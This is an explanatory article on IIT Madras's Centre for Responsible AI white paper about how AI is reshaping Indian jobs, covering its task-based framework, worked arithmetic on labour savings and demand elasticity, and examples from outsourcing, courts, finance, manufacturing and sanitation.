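# The IIT Madras white paper on AI and jobs in India

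## What IIT Madras announced and what it published

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* is a white paper (a public report that sets out a problem and recommends policy) on the effect of artificial intelligence on Indian jobs. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, released it in October 2026. The paper argues that AI usually takes over some of the tasks in a job, rarely the whole job, and that the effect on the worker depends on which tasks those are, on the sector and its regulation, and on what AI costs the employer.

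On 22 October the institute's director, V. Kamakoti, said that IIT Madras would publish a white paper on jobs, reskilling (training workers for different tasks or a different occupation) and global standards for AI. CeRAI's paper came out within days of that announcement. It matches his description well on jobs and loosely on reskilling, but it is doubtful whether it matches on standards.

### The institute, its director and the centre

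IIT Madras is an engineering university in Chennai, on India's south-eastern coast. It opened in 1959 and is one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, a group of highly selective universities that the central government funds. Kamakoti, a computer scientist, became director in January 2022. He had earlier led the IIT Madras group that designed Shakti, a family of open-source microprocessors.

CeRAI is much younger. According to DT Next's *IIT Madras establishes Centre for Responsible AI*, the institute created it to promote the ethical development of AI systems for real-world use, and India is the first place it intends to apply its research. IIT Madras (2025) describes the centre's field as AI governance in India and the Global South. The centre is part of the university's Wadhwani School of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, and Balaraman Ravindran heads both. It also had a semi-official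 role as a "knowledge partner" of the summit that India's technology ministry organised in 2026, according to DT Next's *IIT-Madras CeRAI’s role invaluable in India AI Impact Summit*.

CeRAI writes policy papers and builds software. Its *Launches at the Conclave on AI Governance* lists eight products, including a plan for reporting AI incidents in India, a dataset for detecting stereotypes in the Indian context, a chatbot that explains policy documents to non-experts, and a tool that runs conversational AI through more than 400 test cases. The centre has since taken up legal questions. ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) covers a working paper in which Ravindran and three co-authors ask whether India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 can be used to assign responsibility when an AI product causes harm.

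Researchers at the centre had written about work at least twice before the white paper. One of the eight launches was a study by Omir Kumar and Krishnan Narayanan of how apps and human supervisors together manage gig workers, such as delivery riders and platform drivers. The two had also published a short essay in March 2025. *AI and the Future of Work in India* took up a warning in the Indian government's annual Economic Survey that cheaper and more capable AI threatens the existing workforce. Kumar and Narayanan expected companies concerned about costs to choose automation even where augmentation, meaning AI that helps workers with tasks they still perform, would be more productive. They therefore wanted the state to support augmenting tools through subsidies, tax exemptions and public-private partnerships.

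The 2026 white paper has a different emphasis. It recommends that India keep encouraging the spread of AI, and it focuses mainly on distinguishing between kinds of job change.

### The announcement

Kamakoti said at a conference called "AI Governance 2026" that the coming white paper would identify the sectors where AI may affect employment, propose the retraining that affected workers need to move into other sectors, and cover global standards for AI. The fullest account of his remarks is Jagran's *IIT मद्रास का बड़ा कदम* (2026), a Hindi news report that draws on copy from the agency PTI. Webindia123's *IIT Madras to release white paper on AI jobs, global standards* (2026) gives the same three subjects in English and puts the standards first in its summary.

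Jagran doesn't give the paper's publication date or authors, or explain what "global standards" would mean. The phrase could cover technical specifications for AI products, laws that several countries adopt together, or rules for employers who use AI on their staff. Kamakoti's other remarks that day, including a call for uniform AI rules worldwide, suggest that it refers to regulation. So do his remarks at a two-day CeRAI conclave the previous December, where he stressed that safety frameworks had become urgent as AI enters healthcare, education and decision-making, as DT Next's *IIT-M conclave charts Global South’s roadmap for safe and trusted AI* reports.

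IIT Madras also announced that it would release 500 videos for the general public with a partner that the reports call Better India (presumably the Indian positive-news publisher The Better India). According to Jagran, the videos would cover the use of AI in various fields and improvements in the quality of life. Kamakoti explained to the news agency ANI on the sidelines that AI use is growing so quickly that people need to learn about it, and that somebody needs to develop affordable AI for them to use.

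### The paper

Reports of a CeRAI white paper on jobs appeared four days later, on Monday 26 October. The paper's subtitle calls it a task-based framework for understanding augmentation, displacement, new roles and changes in how jobs are put together. Displacement here means that workers lose work because AI performs tasks they used to do.

The following description relies on three press accounts of the white paper. The longest, IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs* (2026), reproduces whole paragraphs of the document. A shorter ANI report, published by Webindia123 as *AI could change how young employees start their careers in India* (2026), concentrates on junior staff. Deshmukh (2026), in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*, summarises in Japanese an article from the newspaper The Hindu, so its wording has passed through a journalist and a translator, but it includes several details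 that the two agencies left out, such as the white paper's subtitle. All three accounts credit the centre or "the researchers" and name no individual author.

The researchers say they want to change the question in India's public debate, which they describe as whether AI will take a given job. They write that "the accurate picture is a taxonomy rather than a binary". They would ask which tasks AI performs or reshapes in a particular case, when that leads to automation or displacement, and how the employer should redesign the job as a result. To organise the answers, they propose a four-level framework that runs from the single task to the whole labour market.

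The researchers draw on Indian cases from business process outsourcing, manufacturing, small firms, sanitation, financial services, law and software engineering. Including sanitation is unusual and welcome, since most of the literature concerns office workers. According to IANS, the researchers report that every job in their sample has had to be "reimagined" in some way, and that none has simply vanished or carried on as before.

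IANS does not say how the researchers chose the sample behind that result. If they chose jobs that AI had already affected, the sample would almost guarantee the result and reveal little about jobs that AI has not affected. The researchers seem to accept this limitation. They call their taxonomy a source of hypotheses for later research to test and refine, and they list "how widely these pathways occur" among the things still to examine. The paper offers a way to classify cases, with real Indian examples in each category, but it does not estimate how many Indian workers fall into each one.

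IANS also reports that the researchers see the paper as the start of a longer research programme on AI and Indian employment. They next plan to review the evidence systematically, analyse effects by sector and type of work, and conduct field research with employers and workers. They plan to study education and healthcare later. The programme will also connect with existing CeRAI projects, including one on grounding the principles of responsible AI and a study of perceptions with a partner that IANS identifies only as CMC.

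The first instalment has little on the quality of jobs, as opposed to their number and content. Deshmukh reports that the paper acknowledges its framework barely covers the subject because Indian data are so scarce. Pay, workplace surveillance, stress and responsibility for an AI's mistakes are listed as topics for future research.

### Promise against publication

Kamakoti promised to identify the sectors where AI may affect jobs. CeRAI's researchers instead organized their paper by kind of change and used sectors as examples. The closest the paper comes to a list of sectors at risk is a passage, highlighted in the ANI report on Webindia123, about information technology, outsourcing, finance and professional services, where junior jobs often consist of repetitive work that AI could increasingly handle. The paper does not rank industries by risk. The researchers would probably say they want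 to discourage such rankings, because two jobs in one industry can change in opposite ways.

The announcement promised reskilling measures that would equip affected workers for other sectors. The published paper covers reskilling under a recommendation that India pair AI adoption with "structured worker-transition pathways". Neither agency report mentions a specific course, a budget or a sector short of workers that could hire those affected.

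None of the three accounts mentions global standards. The closest point is a remark, quoted by IANS, that automation driven by regulation needs clear liability rules before deployment. Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong, and a country can write them without international agreement. The accounts don't mention the 500 videos either, but a research paper would not be expected to include them.

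It is therefore unclear whether this is the paper that Kamakoti announced. None of the three accounts connects it with his speech. The evidence for a match is circumstantial but decent. The paper and the speech came from the same institute four days apart, and the paper covers two of the three subjects he promised. However, the accounts do not mention the third subject, standards, which he had announced as plainly as the others. The paper may have a passage on standards that no journalist reported. Kamakoti may also have been describing several CeRAI documents as if they were one, or a separate paper may still be to come.

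Another CeRAI white paper has appeared since, but it does not settle the matter. Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M Researchers Moot 'Frugal AI' Model For India* (2026), dated 19 November, covers *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, which Kamakoti released at an "industry conclave on AI governance 2026". It is unclear whether that conclave was the October conference under a longer name or a separate event. The paper recommends that India rely less on very large AI models and build smaller, specialised, multilingual ones that need less computing power, energy and money. This fits Kamakoti's October remark about affordable AI. As Deccan Chronicle describes it, the paper is about neither jobs nor global standards.

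### The Indian workforce in outline

India's Economic Survey for 2023–24 put the country's workforce at nearly 565 million people, more than 45 per cent of them in agriculture. Most Indian workers are in informal employment, which means they work without a secure contract or social insurance. They include street vendors, farm labourers and masons hired by the day. *Roadmap On AI for Inclusive Societal Development* (2025), published by NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, counts 490 million informal workers. That is between eight and nine in every ten workers, though the share is approximate because the two figures come from different exercises.

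Employment growth has done little to change this picture. In *India's Jobs in Transition*, Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used the government's Periodic Labour Force Survey to map employment between 2018 and 2025. They found that employment grew, but much of the increase was in agricultural self-employment and low-skill work outside farming. The office jobs that dominate the debate about AI were not the main source of new work.

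Those office jobs are concentrated in information technology and business process outsourcing (BPO), which covers call centres, back offices and similar work that a firm does for client companies, many of them abroad. Nasscom, the industry's trade association, put the whole technology workforce, including BPO, at about 5.8 million in the financial year that ended in March 2025, or roughly one in a hundred Indian workers. But the industry also earns much of India's export income and has long hired new graduates in large numbers.

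Micro, small and medium enterprises, or MSMEs, fall between the large outsourcing companies and street vendors in size. Indian law defines them by upper limits on investment in plant and equipment and on yearly turnover. Since April 2025, these limits have been 25 million rupees of investment and 100 million of turnover for a micro firm, and 1.25 billion and 5 billion for a medium firm. In her February 2025 budget speech, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said that more than 10 million registered MSMEs employed 75 million people and accounted for 36 per cent of manufacturing and 45 per cent of exports. Many more small businesses never register.

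CeRAI sampled several parts of the economy, including sanitation, small firms, software and law. Its warning about junior staff applies mainly to formal employers that hire graduates, where few Indians work but many of the better-paid careers begin.

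## Tasks, jobs, occupations and the labour market

CeRAI's researchers distinguish four levels at which AI can change work: the task, the job, the occupation and the labour-market outcome. IANS lists these levels without the researchers' definitions, so the table gives their usual meanings in labour economics and applies them to a telephone helpline for people with health insurance.

| Level | Usual meaning | On the helpline |
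|---|---|---|
| Task | One piece of work within a job | Checking whether a policy covers a treatment |
| Job | The bundle of tasks that one worker does for one employer | Answering policyholders' calls for a BPO company |
| Occupation | A class of similar jobs across employers | Customer-support agents |
| Labour-market outcome | What happens in total to employment, pay and hiring | Whether support agents, and everyone else, find work and at what wage |

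Most public worry about AI is about the labour market, but most evidence about what AI can do is about tasks. Inferring labour market effects from that evidence takes three steps (from tasks to jobs, from jobs to occupations, and from occupations to the labour market), and each step needs new information.

### One helpline job at four levels

The helpline example comes from *AI Adoption*, a 2024 discussion document from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. It divides the agent's work into six tasks: greeting the caller, asking for the policy number and other details, listening to the question, finding the answer in the policy document or the insurer's claims system, judging whether the caller is satisfied, and passing unhappy callers to a senior colleague.

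Suppose a BPO company finds that AI handles the first four of the six tasks as well as its staff do. Those four tasks may not be two-thirds of the work, because a greeting takes seconds and an angry caller can take half an hour. The company has to measure the time its staff spend on each task before it knows how much labour AI would save.

Even a careful measurement in minutes doesn't determine what happens to the job. With the same test result, the company could give each agent more calls, have agents deal only with difficult callers, add other work such as chasing missing hospital bills, or cut staff. The choice would depend on its contracts, costs and number of customers. According to Webindia123, the white paper says workers may keep the decisions, the unusual cases and the responsibility for results after AI has taken over other activities.

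An occupation includes jobs at many employers, who may choose differently. A small insurer may not be able to afford to connect AI to its records, and a regulator may require a bank to keep a person on the line. Job titles also make it harder to count the jobs in an occupation. Deshmukh mentions a new role in the white paper, the "AI escalation specialist", who takes over cases that AI cannot resolve. If a company gives that title to a former support agent, official statistics could show one occupation shrinking and another growing, even though the company still employs the same person.

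Finally, a fall in the number of support agents doesn't show how total employment changes. The agents may find work in a growing industry, or they may crowd into other jobs and push down pay there. *Interactions of Artificial Intelligence with India's Labour Market*, a study from the Indian research institute ICRIER, makes the general point that these outcomes depend heavily on policy and institutions, and that technology doesn't fix them in advance.

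The newspaper columnist Shankkar Aiyar is more pessimistic. In *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, Aiyar (2026) writes that AI "takes over tasks first, and jobs follow", and points to bots that close loans at the lender Bajaj Finance and a Xiaomi plant that makes smartphones with no workers on site. CeRAI's framework allows for such cases, since the researchers deny only that the loss of a task leads automatically to the loss of a job. Neither a few striking companies nor CeRAI's own sample is enough to establish how often it does.

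### The economics behind the framework

Economists have analysed technology in terms of tasks for more than twenty years. The founding paper is *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who wanted to explain why computers seemed to raise the demand for graduates in the United States. The computers of the time followed explicit rules, so they could replace people in routine tasks, whether mental (bookkeeping) or manual (repetitive assembly). They also made people more productive in non-routine work such as solving problems or persuading a client.

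Autor, Levy and Murnane tested this on American data from 1960 to 1998. They found that where computers spread fastest, labour moved out of routine tasks and into non-routine mental ones. Much of this change happened within occupations whose titles stayed the same. Counting the number of secretaries, for example, would not have shown how their daily work changed.

Their distinction between routine and non-routine work is a poor guide to today's AI, which can answer an unfamiliar complaint without a pre-written rule. Their method of studying a job by its tasks has held up better than their prediction about which tasks were safe from automation.

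Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later used tasks to explain the total demand for labour. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) they distinguish three effects. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the tasks that remain (the productivity effect). New technology can also create tasks in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect), such as reviewing an AI system's answers for mistakes.

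The balance between the three can change over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that in the United States displacement had sped up since the late 1980s while the creation of new tasks had slowed. They also warned about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but hardly reduce costs. A mediocre helpline bot could reduce employment more than an excellent one, because it replaces agents without making the service much cheaper.

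The Takshashila document applied task-based thinking to Indian services two years before CeRAI's white paper. The earlier document is mainly a guide for companies that develop AI, and it describes how to filter tasks in stages. A company first lists the tasks that AI can do, then compares the maturity of the technology with the return on investment. Next it considers the expected harm from errors (their probability multiplied by the damage they would do) and whether anyone can check or explain the AI's answer. Resistance from unions, established firms and governments may still delay the use of AI for tasks that pass.

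Takshashila Institution applied these filters to information technology. It classed code generation as a task for augmentation, and routine production support, such as monitoring systems and resolving simple tickets, as a task for replacement. The two tasks scored the same on maturity, return and explainability, so the different classifications depended on a judgement about the damage errors could do and the need for human review. That judgement dates from 2024, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

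The document also uses World Economic Forum forecasts to argue that adoption lags behind capability. In 2020 the Forum expected machines to do 47 per cent of work by 2025, up from 33 per cent, but its 2023 report put the share at only 34 per cent. *Impact of AI on White Collar Indian Work* (Rajmohan, 2025) notes that India's Economic Survey for 2024–25 also concluded that estimates of AI's effect on the labour market might prove too high. Both assessments came before agents could do hours of work unaided, so they are a better guide to how slowly companies adopted AI in the past than to adoption from now on.

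### How a labour saving becomes a gain or loss of jobs

A short formula shows how the displacement and productivity effects can offset each other. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of output by a share s. On the helpline, s = 0.4 means that a call that used to take an agent ten minutes now takes six. Suppose also that labour is the company's only cost, that AI is free, and that the company passes the whole saving to customers. The price then falls to (1 − s) times its old level.

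Customers respond to the lower price by buying more. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, e. When e is 1, a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about 1 per cent. If e stays the same at every price, sales grow to (1 − s)^(−e) times their old level. Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it changes by a factor of

(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

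Imagine a company with 100 agents who answer 10,000 calls a day. With s = 0.4, it could answer the same calls with 60. How many agents it actually employs depends on how many more calls it sells at the lower price:

| Elasticity (e) | Calls a day after the price cut | Agents needed | Employment multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,910 | 77 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 16,667 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 21,517 | 129 | 1.29 |

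The same AI system can therefore eliminate 23 jobs, leave the total unchanged or add 29. The company could not predict which by testing the software alone.

The simple formula's assumptions favour employment, including the assumption that agents' wages are the only cost. A BPO company also pays for offices, telephone lines and managers. If wages make up 60 per cent of its costs and the other costs stay the same for each call, a 40 per cent labour saving lowers the price by only 24 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the company then needs 91 agents, compared with 129 under the simple formula. Keeping all 100 agents in work would require an elasticity of almost 1.9, rather than 1.

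AI also costs money. If the company whose only original cost is labour spends a tenth of the original cost of each call on AI, the price now falls by 30 per cent, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the company employs 102 agents. If AI cost as much as the labour it saved, the price would not fall at all and only 60 agents would remain. This is the arithmetic behind Acemoglu and Restrepo's so-so technologies. It matters particularly in India, because low wages make a given AI bill larger relative to the cost of the labour it replaces. Low wages also give employers less reason to buy AI.

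The assumption that customers receive the whole saving is doubtful in outsourcing. If the company keeps the saving as profit, its price and sales don't change, and it needs 60 agents whatever the elasticity. If it passes on half, it needs 84 at an elasticity of 1.5. The company's owners may create work elsewhere by spending or investing the profit, but that work counts towards the labour-market total and may not go to anyone from the helpline. Also, the insurer usually pays for the call, not the caller, and a lower price will lead the insurer to buy more only if it wants to offer more support.

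Elasticity also depends on whose sales one measures. A BPO company that adopts AI first can undercut its rivals and win their contracts, so demand for its own services may be very elastic. If every company then cuts its prices, they cannot all take business from one another. The early adopter may truthfully report that AI led it to hire more people while the occupation as a whole shrinks, and people often wrongly generalise from such a company to the occupation. India could similarly gain work from other outsourcing countries even if support employment falls worldwide.

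The formula also holds wages constant, leaves out new tasks, and assumes that e is the same at every price. The last assumption is reasonable for a small price cut but much less so for a large one.

There is little evidence on the value of e for Indian outsourcing. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) gives two scenarios for customer service, which employed 2 to 2.5 million people in 2023. Employment could fall to 1.8 million, or rise to 3.1 million if India "acts strategically". These figures are 0.80 and 1.38 times the midpoint of the 2023 range, a spread similar to the one in the table. The scenarios are not estimates of elasticity, and the difference between them depends partly on policy, but they show that NITI Aayog considered both a loss and a gain possible.

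ICRIER's study describes India's growth as having "weak employment elasticity", meaning that output has grown without creating many jobs. This elasticity is easy to confuse with e, which concerns how orders respond to prices. If e is high, a BPO company can expect lower prices to bring in orders, but weak employment elasticity is a reason to doubt that growth in the rest of the economy will absorb the people the company no longer needs.

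### When AI takes over a workflow

So far AI has taken over tasks one at a time. AI agents are systems that work toward a goal in many steps, using other software along the way. They can take over a whole workflow, the series of tasks that leads to a result. An agent handling an insurance claim might read the policy, request a missing bill, calculate the payment and write to the customer.

CeRAI's researchers use the task as their basic unit, but they concede, in a passage that IANS quotes, that "the unit of change may itself shift from the task towards the workflow" as AI moves towards limited decisions and whole workflows. They maintain that the mechanisms in their paper will still determine whether the result is displacement, augmentation or a redesigned job.

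The concession complicates the framework because tasks fit inside jobs and jobs fit inside occupations, but a workflow often runs across several jobs. An insurance claim may pass from a helpline agent to a claims processor and then to an auditor. AI that handles the claim from start to finish takes work from all three and removes the effort of passing the file along, which may not appear on anyone's list of tasks. A researcher who studied each job separately could find three slightly smaller jobs and miss that the employer could combine them into one.

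In its helpline example, Takshashila's document had already assessed the call as a whole, after listing the agent's six tasks, rather than assessing each task. It judged the technology to be mature and cheap compared with hiring people, and shortlisted the entire application for AI. The document also describes a job as responsibility for an outcome, and accepts that some jobs may disappear when AI can deliver that outcome on its own.

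*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) examines the economics of such sequences. It calls the smallest pieces of work "steps". A person can do a step by hand, or use AI and check the result, which is augmentation. AI can also do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last one. The paper calls this a chain, and in its model only the unchecked steps count as automated. In one example, a data scientist asks AI for a report and lets it fetch the data and run the analysis along the way.

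A chain of AI steps can be checked all at once, which saves time, so it can be worth giving AI a step that a person would do better. In an invented example, answering a claims query involves three steps. Finding the records takes a person three minutes, deciding which clause applies takes one, and writing the reply takes three. Checking AI's work takes one minute, whether it has done one step or all three. AI makes no mistakes in the first and last steps, but it picks the wrong clause one time in ten.

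The query takes seven minutes by hand. An employer who considers each step separately would give AI the records and the reply, which each take a minute to check. The worker would still choose the clause, because checking AI's choice takes as long as making it. The query would then take three minutes. If AI does all three steps, the worker makes one check and redoes everything by hand in the one case in ten that fails, which takes 1.7 minutes on average. The fastest arrangement therefore gives AI the choice of clause, which a study of separate tasks would have left to a person.

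The example also shows why employment might change suddenly. The chain beats the three-minute arrangement only if AI chooses the right clause at least about 71 per cent of the time. Improving its accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent saves the employer nothing, because a person still does that step. Once accuracy passes the threshold, the worker no longer does the step, and every further improvement saves labour. Demirer and colleagues find the same pattern in their more general model, where better AI can have little effect for a while and then cause an employer to reorganise the work.

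A chain forms only where AI can do neighbouring steps. If the law required a person to choose the clause, the chain would break and the query would still take three minutes. Two occupations with the same share of AI-suitable tasks could therefore face very different changes. Exposure estimates that count such tasks would miss this difference.

Demirer and colleagues tested their model on documented business processes and on American occupations, whose tasks they had a language model put in order. They combined these sequences with existing data on how people use Anthropic's AI. The steps AI did were next to one another far more often than expected by chance. Among similar steps, AI was more likely to do those whose neighbours it also did, and it was used less in workflows where the steps suited to it were scattered. Neighbouring steps may resemble each other in ways the data don't capture,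 so the results support the model but don't prove that AI does adjacent steps because this reduces checking. The data also don't show whether anyone lost a job.

The best recent evidence on long tasks comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, covers how the company's own researchers use agents. Without help, the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A query on an insurance helpline takes minutes, so its length alone is unlikely to prevent automation.

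The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed in 75 per cent of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen 2026) reports all three figures, along with OpenAI's view that people remain central to AI development. Tasks are still worth studying when AI takes on workflows, because one unreliable step can spoil everything that follows.

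These results apply only partly to Indian support work. OpenAI's researchers are experts who choose which tasks to delegate and can recognise a bad result. They also spend freely, and the heaviest users run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents, according to Udinmwen. No BPO company could pay that to replace a helpline agent, but answering questions about a policy needs far less computing power than AI research.

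Task-by-task analysis probably understates displacement where AI-suitable tasks are adjacent and one check at the end is enough. In the hypothetical claims query, it would predict a labour saving of 57 per cent, while handling the tasks as a chain saves 76 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the earlier assumptions, a company with 100 agents would keep 65 if the saving were 57 per cent and 49 if it were 76 per cent.

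In principle, a larger saving could also create more jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, the formula gives 153 agents without the chain and 203 with it. But keeping 203 agents busy would require more than eight times as many queries, and people have a limited number of questions about their health insurance. Even if demand responds strongly to a modest price cut, it is likely to stop growing well before that point. The more of a support workflow AI can complete, the harder it becomes for extra demand to make up for the labour AI saves.

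## Jobs that AI leads and jobs that people lead

CeRAI's researchers sort the Indian jobs they studied into two groups, which they call regimes. In an AI-led job, AI does most of the skilled work and the person mainly checks it. An example is a technical translator who used to write every page of a manual and now checks a machine's version for mistakes. In a human-led job, the person does the main work and uses AI as a productivity tool. An example is a lawyer who has AI search for precedents but chooses the argument and presents it in court.

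According to IANS, the researchers divide each regime into "policy-relevant sub-types", but none of the press accounts lists them. IANS does quote three ways jobs in the sample changed: AI helped with particular tasks, tasks moved between people and machines, or a new role developed around operating the machine.

Another study, *Organizing Around AI*, suggests how the human-led jobs might be subdivided. It draws on interviews with engineers and managers and distinguishes two uses of AI. In "core task augmentation", AI helps with the work that defines the role and that the worker can verify, such as an engineer's code. In "meta-work automation", AI takes over the chores around the core judgements, such as summarising, filling in templates and sorting requests. The difference probably matters for job security, because engineers who stop writing meeting summaries keep the skill their employer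 pays for, but they may not keep it if their AI writes better code every year.

### Where the line falls

A job is AI-led if AI has automated most of its "skill bundle", but the press accounts don't explain how the researchers measure that. On the insurance helpline described earlier, AI could handle four of the agent's six tasks, so the job is AI-led by number of tasks. It is human-led by hours if the other two tasks take up 70 per cent of the agent's day. Weighting each skill by its pay could also change the classification.

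The "AI escalation specialist", who steps in when AI fails, is also hard to classify. AI does most of the company's support work, so the service as a whole looks AI-led. But the specialist spends her day solving hard cases herself rather than checking AI's answers, so her own job looks more human-led than it did before.

Whether AI or a person leads a job doesn't determine how many people an employer needs, so AI-led jobs aren't necessarily endangered and human-led jobs aren't necessarily safe. Suppose AI lets a software engineer, who still directs the work, finish in one day what used to take three. If demand for the software stays the same, the employer needs only a third as many engineers. By contrast, Aiyar counts radiologists among the safer workers, because the rules require a person to sign off on each scan even after AI has read it. If signing off means reading the whole scan again,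 the hospital saves no labour, however much of the skilled work AI can do.

Jobs can also move between the people-led and AI-led categories without changing title. A programmer who accepted suggestions for the next line of code in 2023 was clearly in charge, but the job of one who describes a feature, lets an agent build it and reviews the result is close to the definition of AI-led. A classification of Indian software work should therefore state when it was made.

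### What happened in the seven sectors

The press accounts describe tasks and new roles in the white paper's seven sectors but not individual employers, so most of the examples here come from other sources.

Deshmukh lists three tasks from the white paper that AI can now automate: resetting passwords, checking basic contracts and writing routine code. Resetting passwords is typical of outsourced technical support, where people keep the harder queries. Aiyar writes in his column that AI agents at LimeChat and Haptik, two Indian chatbot companies, handle 95 per cent of customer queries and have cut staffing by four-fifths. A fifth of the staff therefore handle a twentieth of the queries, so if they are as busy as before, each remaining query takes about four times as long as the average one used to. Both companies have reason to advertise their best results, but the pattern is plausible. People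 in Indian call centres may also keep conversations that mix languages, because AI tends to perform worse on these, according to Deshmukh's account of the white paper.

In software, AI writes the routine code, while engineers still decide what to build and whether it works. Desikan (2026) argues in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, an essay on developers' working conditions under generative AI, that those who benefit tend to be senior and to live in the Global North. India has many senior engineers, but its outsourcing industry grew by hiring junior ones. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reports that the industry's biggest firms are now hiring far fewer graduates.

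Indian courts have both AI-led and human-led work. Since November 2025, trial courts in Kerala have had to use a speech-to-text system called Adalat AI to record what witnesses say, which judges and court staff used to write or type themselves. The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 also lets district courts use approved AI tools for translation if a qualified translator or a judge verifies the result, so the translator's job has moved towards checking. Judges' work stays human-led because the same policy forbids them to use AI to reach findings or decide cases.

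Finance has a similar mix. Bajaj Finance's bots can call a customer and close a loan. But when an Indian bank identifies a new customer by video, the central bank's rules require an authorised official to conduct the call, even if software matches the customer's face to the identity document.

The press accounts mention one new role in manufacturing, the robot operator. Aiyar adds that Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, has set up a laboratory in Pune for "dark" factories, which run without workers on the floor. A photograph with his column shows factory workers in Karur, a textile town in Tamil Nadu, with cameras strapped to their heads. American technology companies buy such recordings to train robots, according to Huxiu's *年轻人不应幻想借AI实现阶层逆袭？* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of a Financial Times report. The job of a worker who sews and films is still nominally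 human-led, but the filming may help to build the machine that replaces her.

The accounts describe what limits MSMEs' use of AI more than they give examples of it. According to Deshmukh, large companies can pay the fixed cost of connecting an advanced model to their own systems, while small ones depend more on narrow or subsidised tools. A workshop owner who does her own bookkeeping might use such a tool without dismissing anyone, because she never employed a bookkeeper.

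The white paper's categories fit sanitation least well. The best-known Indian sanitation machine is Bandicoot, which the Kerala company Genrobotics introduced in 2018. Workers lower a robotic unit into a manhole, where it scoops out the waste while an operator at the surface steers it using cameras. Genrobotics has trained former manual cleaners to operate it. The machine does all the physical work and the operator makes the decisions, so the job is in one sense human-led, but it barely resembles manual cleaning. Bandicoot is also closer to a remote-controlled machine than to what most people mean by AI.

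### Five reasons to automate

The researchers found five recurring reasons for bringing in AI and matched each with a different response. This table condenses a passage that IANS quotes.

| Reason for automating | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Cutting costs | Support for workers who have to move, and vigilance against automating too much |
| Gaining abilities that only the most advanced AI has | Investment to make such AI affordable, not just available |
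| Meeting regulatory requirements | Clear liability rules before deployment |
| Removing people from dangerous work | Funding that doesn't depend on saving money |
| Repairing service after automation failed | Humility about how far automation can go |

Most people who worry about AI expect employers to use it to cut costs. Kumar and Narayanan consider low-value service jobs the most vulnerable to this in India. For example, Rajmohan reports that PhonePe, one of the country's largest payment apps, cut its customer-support staff by 60 per cent over five years as it moved to AI. UPI, the national network that carries its payments, grew from about 5 billion transactions in the year to March 2019 to about 131 billion in the year to March 2024. If PhonePe grew at the same rate as the network, its support staff per payment fell by more than 98 per cent. AI can't explain all of that, since a more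 reliable app also produces fewer complaints. But the example is a reason not to rely on growth to protect support jobs. Cheaper customer support wasn't why Indians started paying by phone, and PhonePe cut its support staff despite the enormous rise in payments.

The second reason, capability, applies when an organisation wants to do something it could not do before. In 2023 AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and partners including Microsoft introduced Jugalbandi, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers villagers' questions about government schemes in several Indian languages. It combined Indian translation software with OpenAI's models, then among the most advanced. No government department employed enough multilingual advisers to offer the same service, so the chatbot had few salaried jobs to replace. However, agents who explain schemes for a fee might lose customers.

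The researchers' emphasis on affordability makes sense here. India's government already rents out tens of thousands of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, at subsidised rates. This helps groups that train or run their own models, but it doesn't lower the price an American company charges a small Indian firm for each query to its best model. Whether the firm can use that model may depend on that price.

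Regulation can require automation as well as restrain it. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, requires banks to use software that raises an alert when a customer's transactions don't fit the expected pattern. No staff could watch hundreds of millions of payments a day. The Reserve Bank's innovation arm has also developed MuleHunter.AI, a machine-learning tool that looks for accounts fraudsters use to move stolen money. People still investigate the alerts. If a false alarm led a bank to freeze an honest shopkeeper's account for a week, the shopkeeper could blame the bank, the software supplier or the official who approved the freeze. CeRAI's researchers want the law to settle who is liable before such systems go into use.

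Sewer cleaning shows why safety needs its own category. A 2013 law forbids employers to send people into sewers without protective equipment, but the government still counted 377 deaths from cleaning sewers and septic tanks between 2019 and 2023. Employers have little financial reason to buy a machine. If a robot costs 4 million rupees and a casual worker earns 600 rupees a day, the robot costs as much as about 6,700 days of labour, before fuel, repairs or the operator's pay. A city that waited for the robot to save money would keep sending people into sewers. The Takshashila Institution's earlier framework gives almost no weight to worker safety as a reason to automate. Its filter for harm counts the damage that AI's errors could do, which is a reason against automation, but leaves out the danger to the worker.

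The best-known cases of companies reversing failed automation happened outside India. In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. A few months later Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 call-centre jobs and offered the workers their jobs back, after a new voice bot failed to reduce the pressure on staff. Klarna's reversal was only partial. It kept its assistant, and by the end of 2025 estimated that it was doing the work of about 850 agents.

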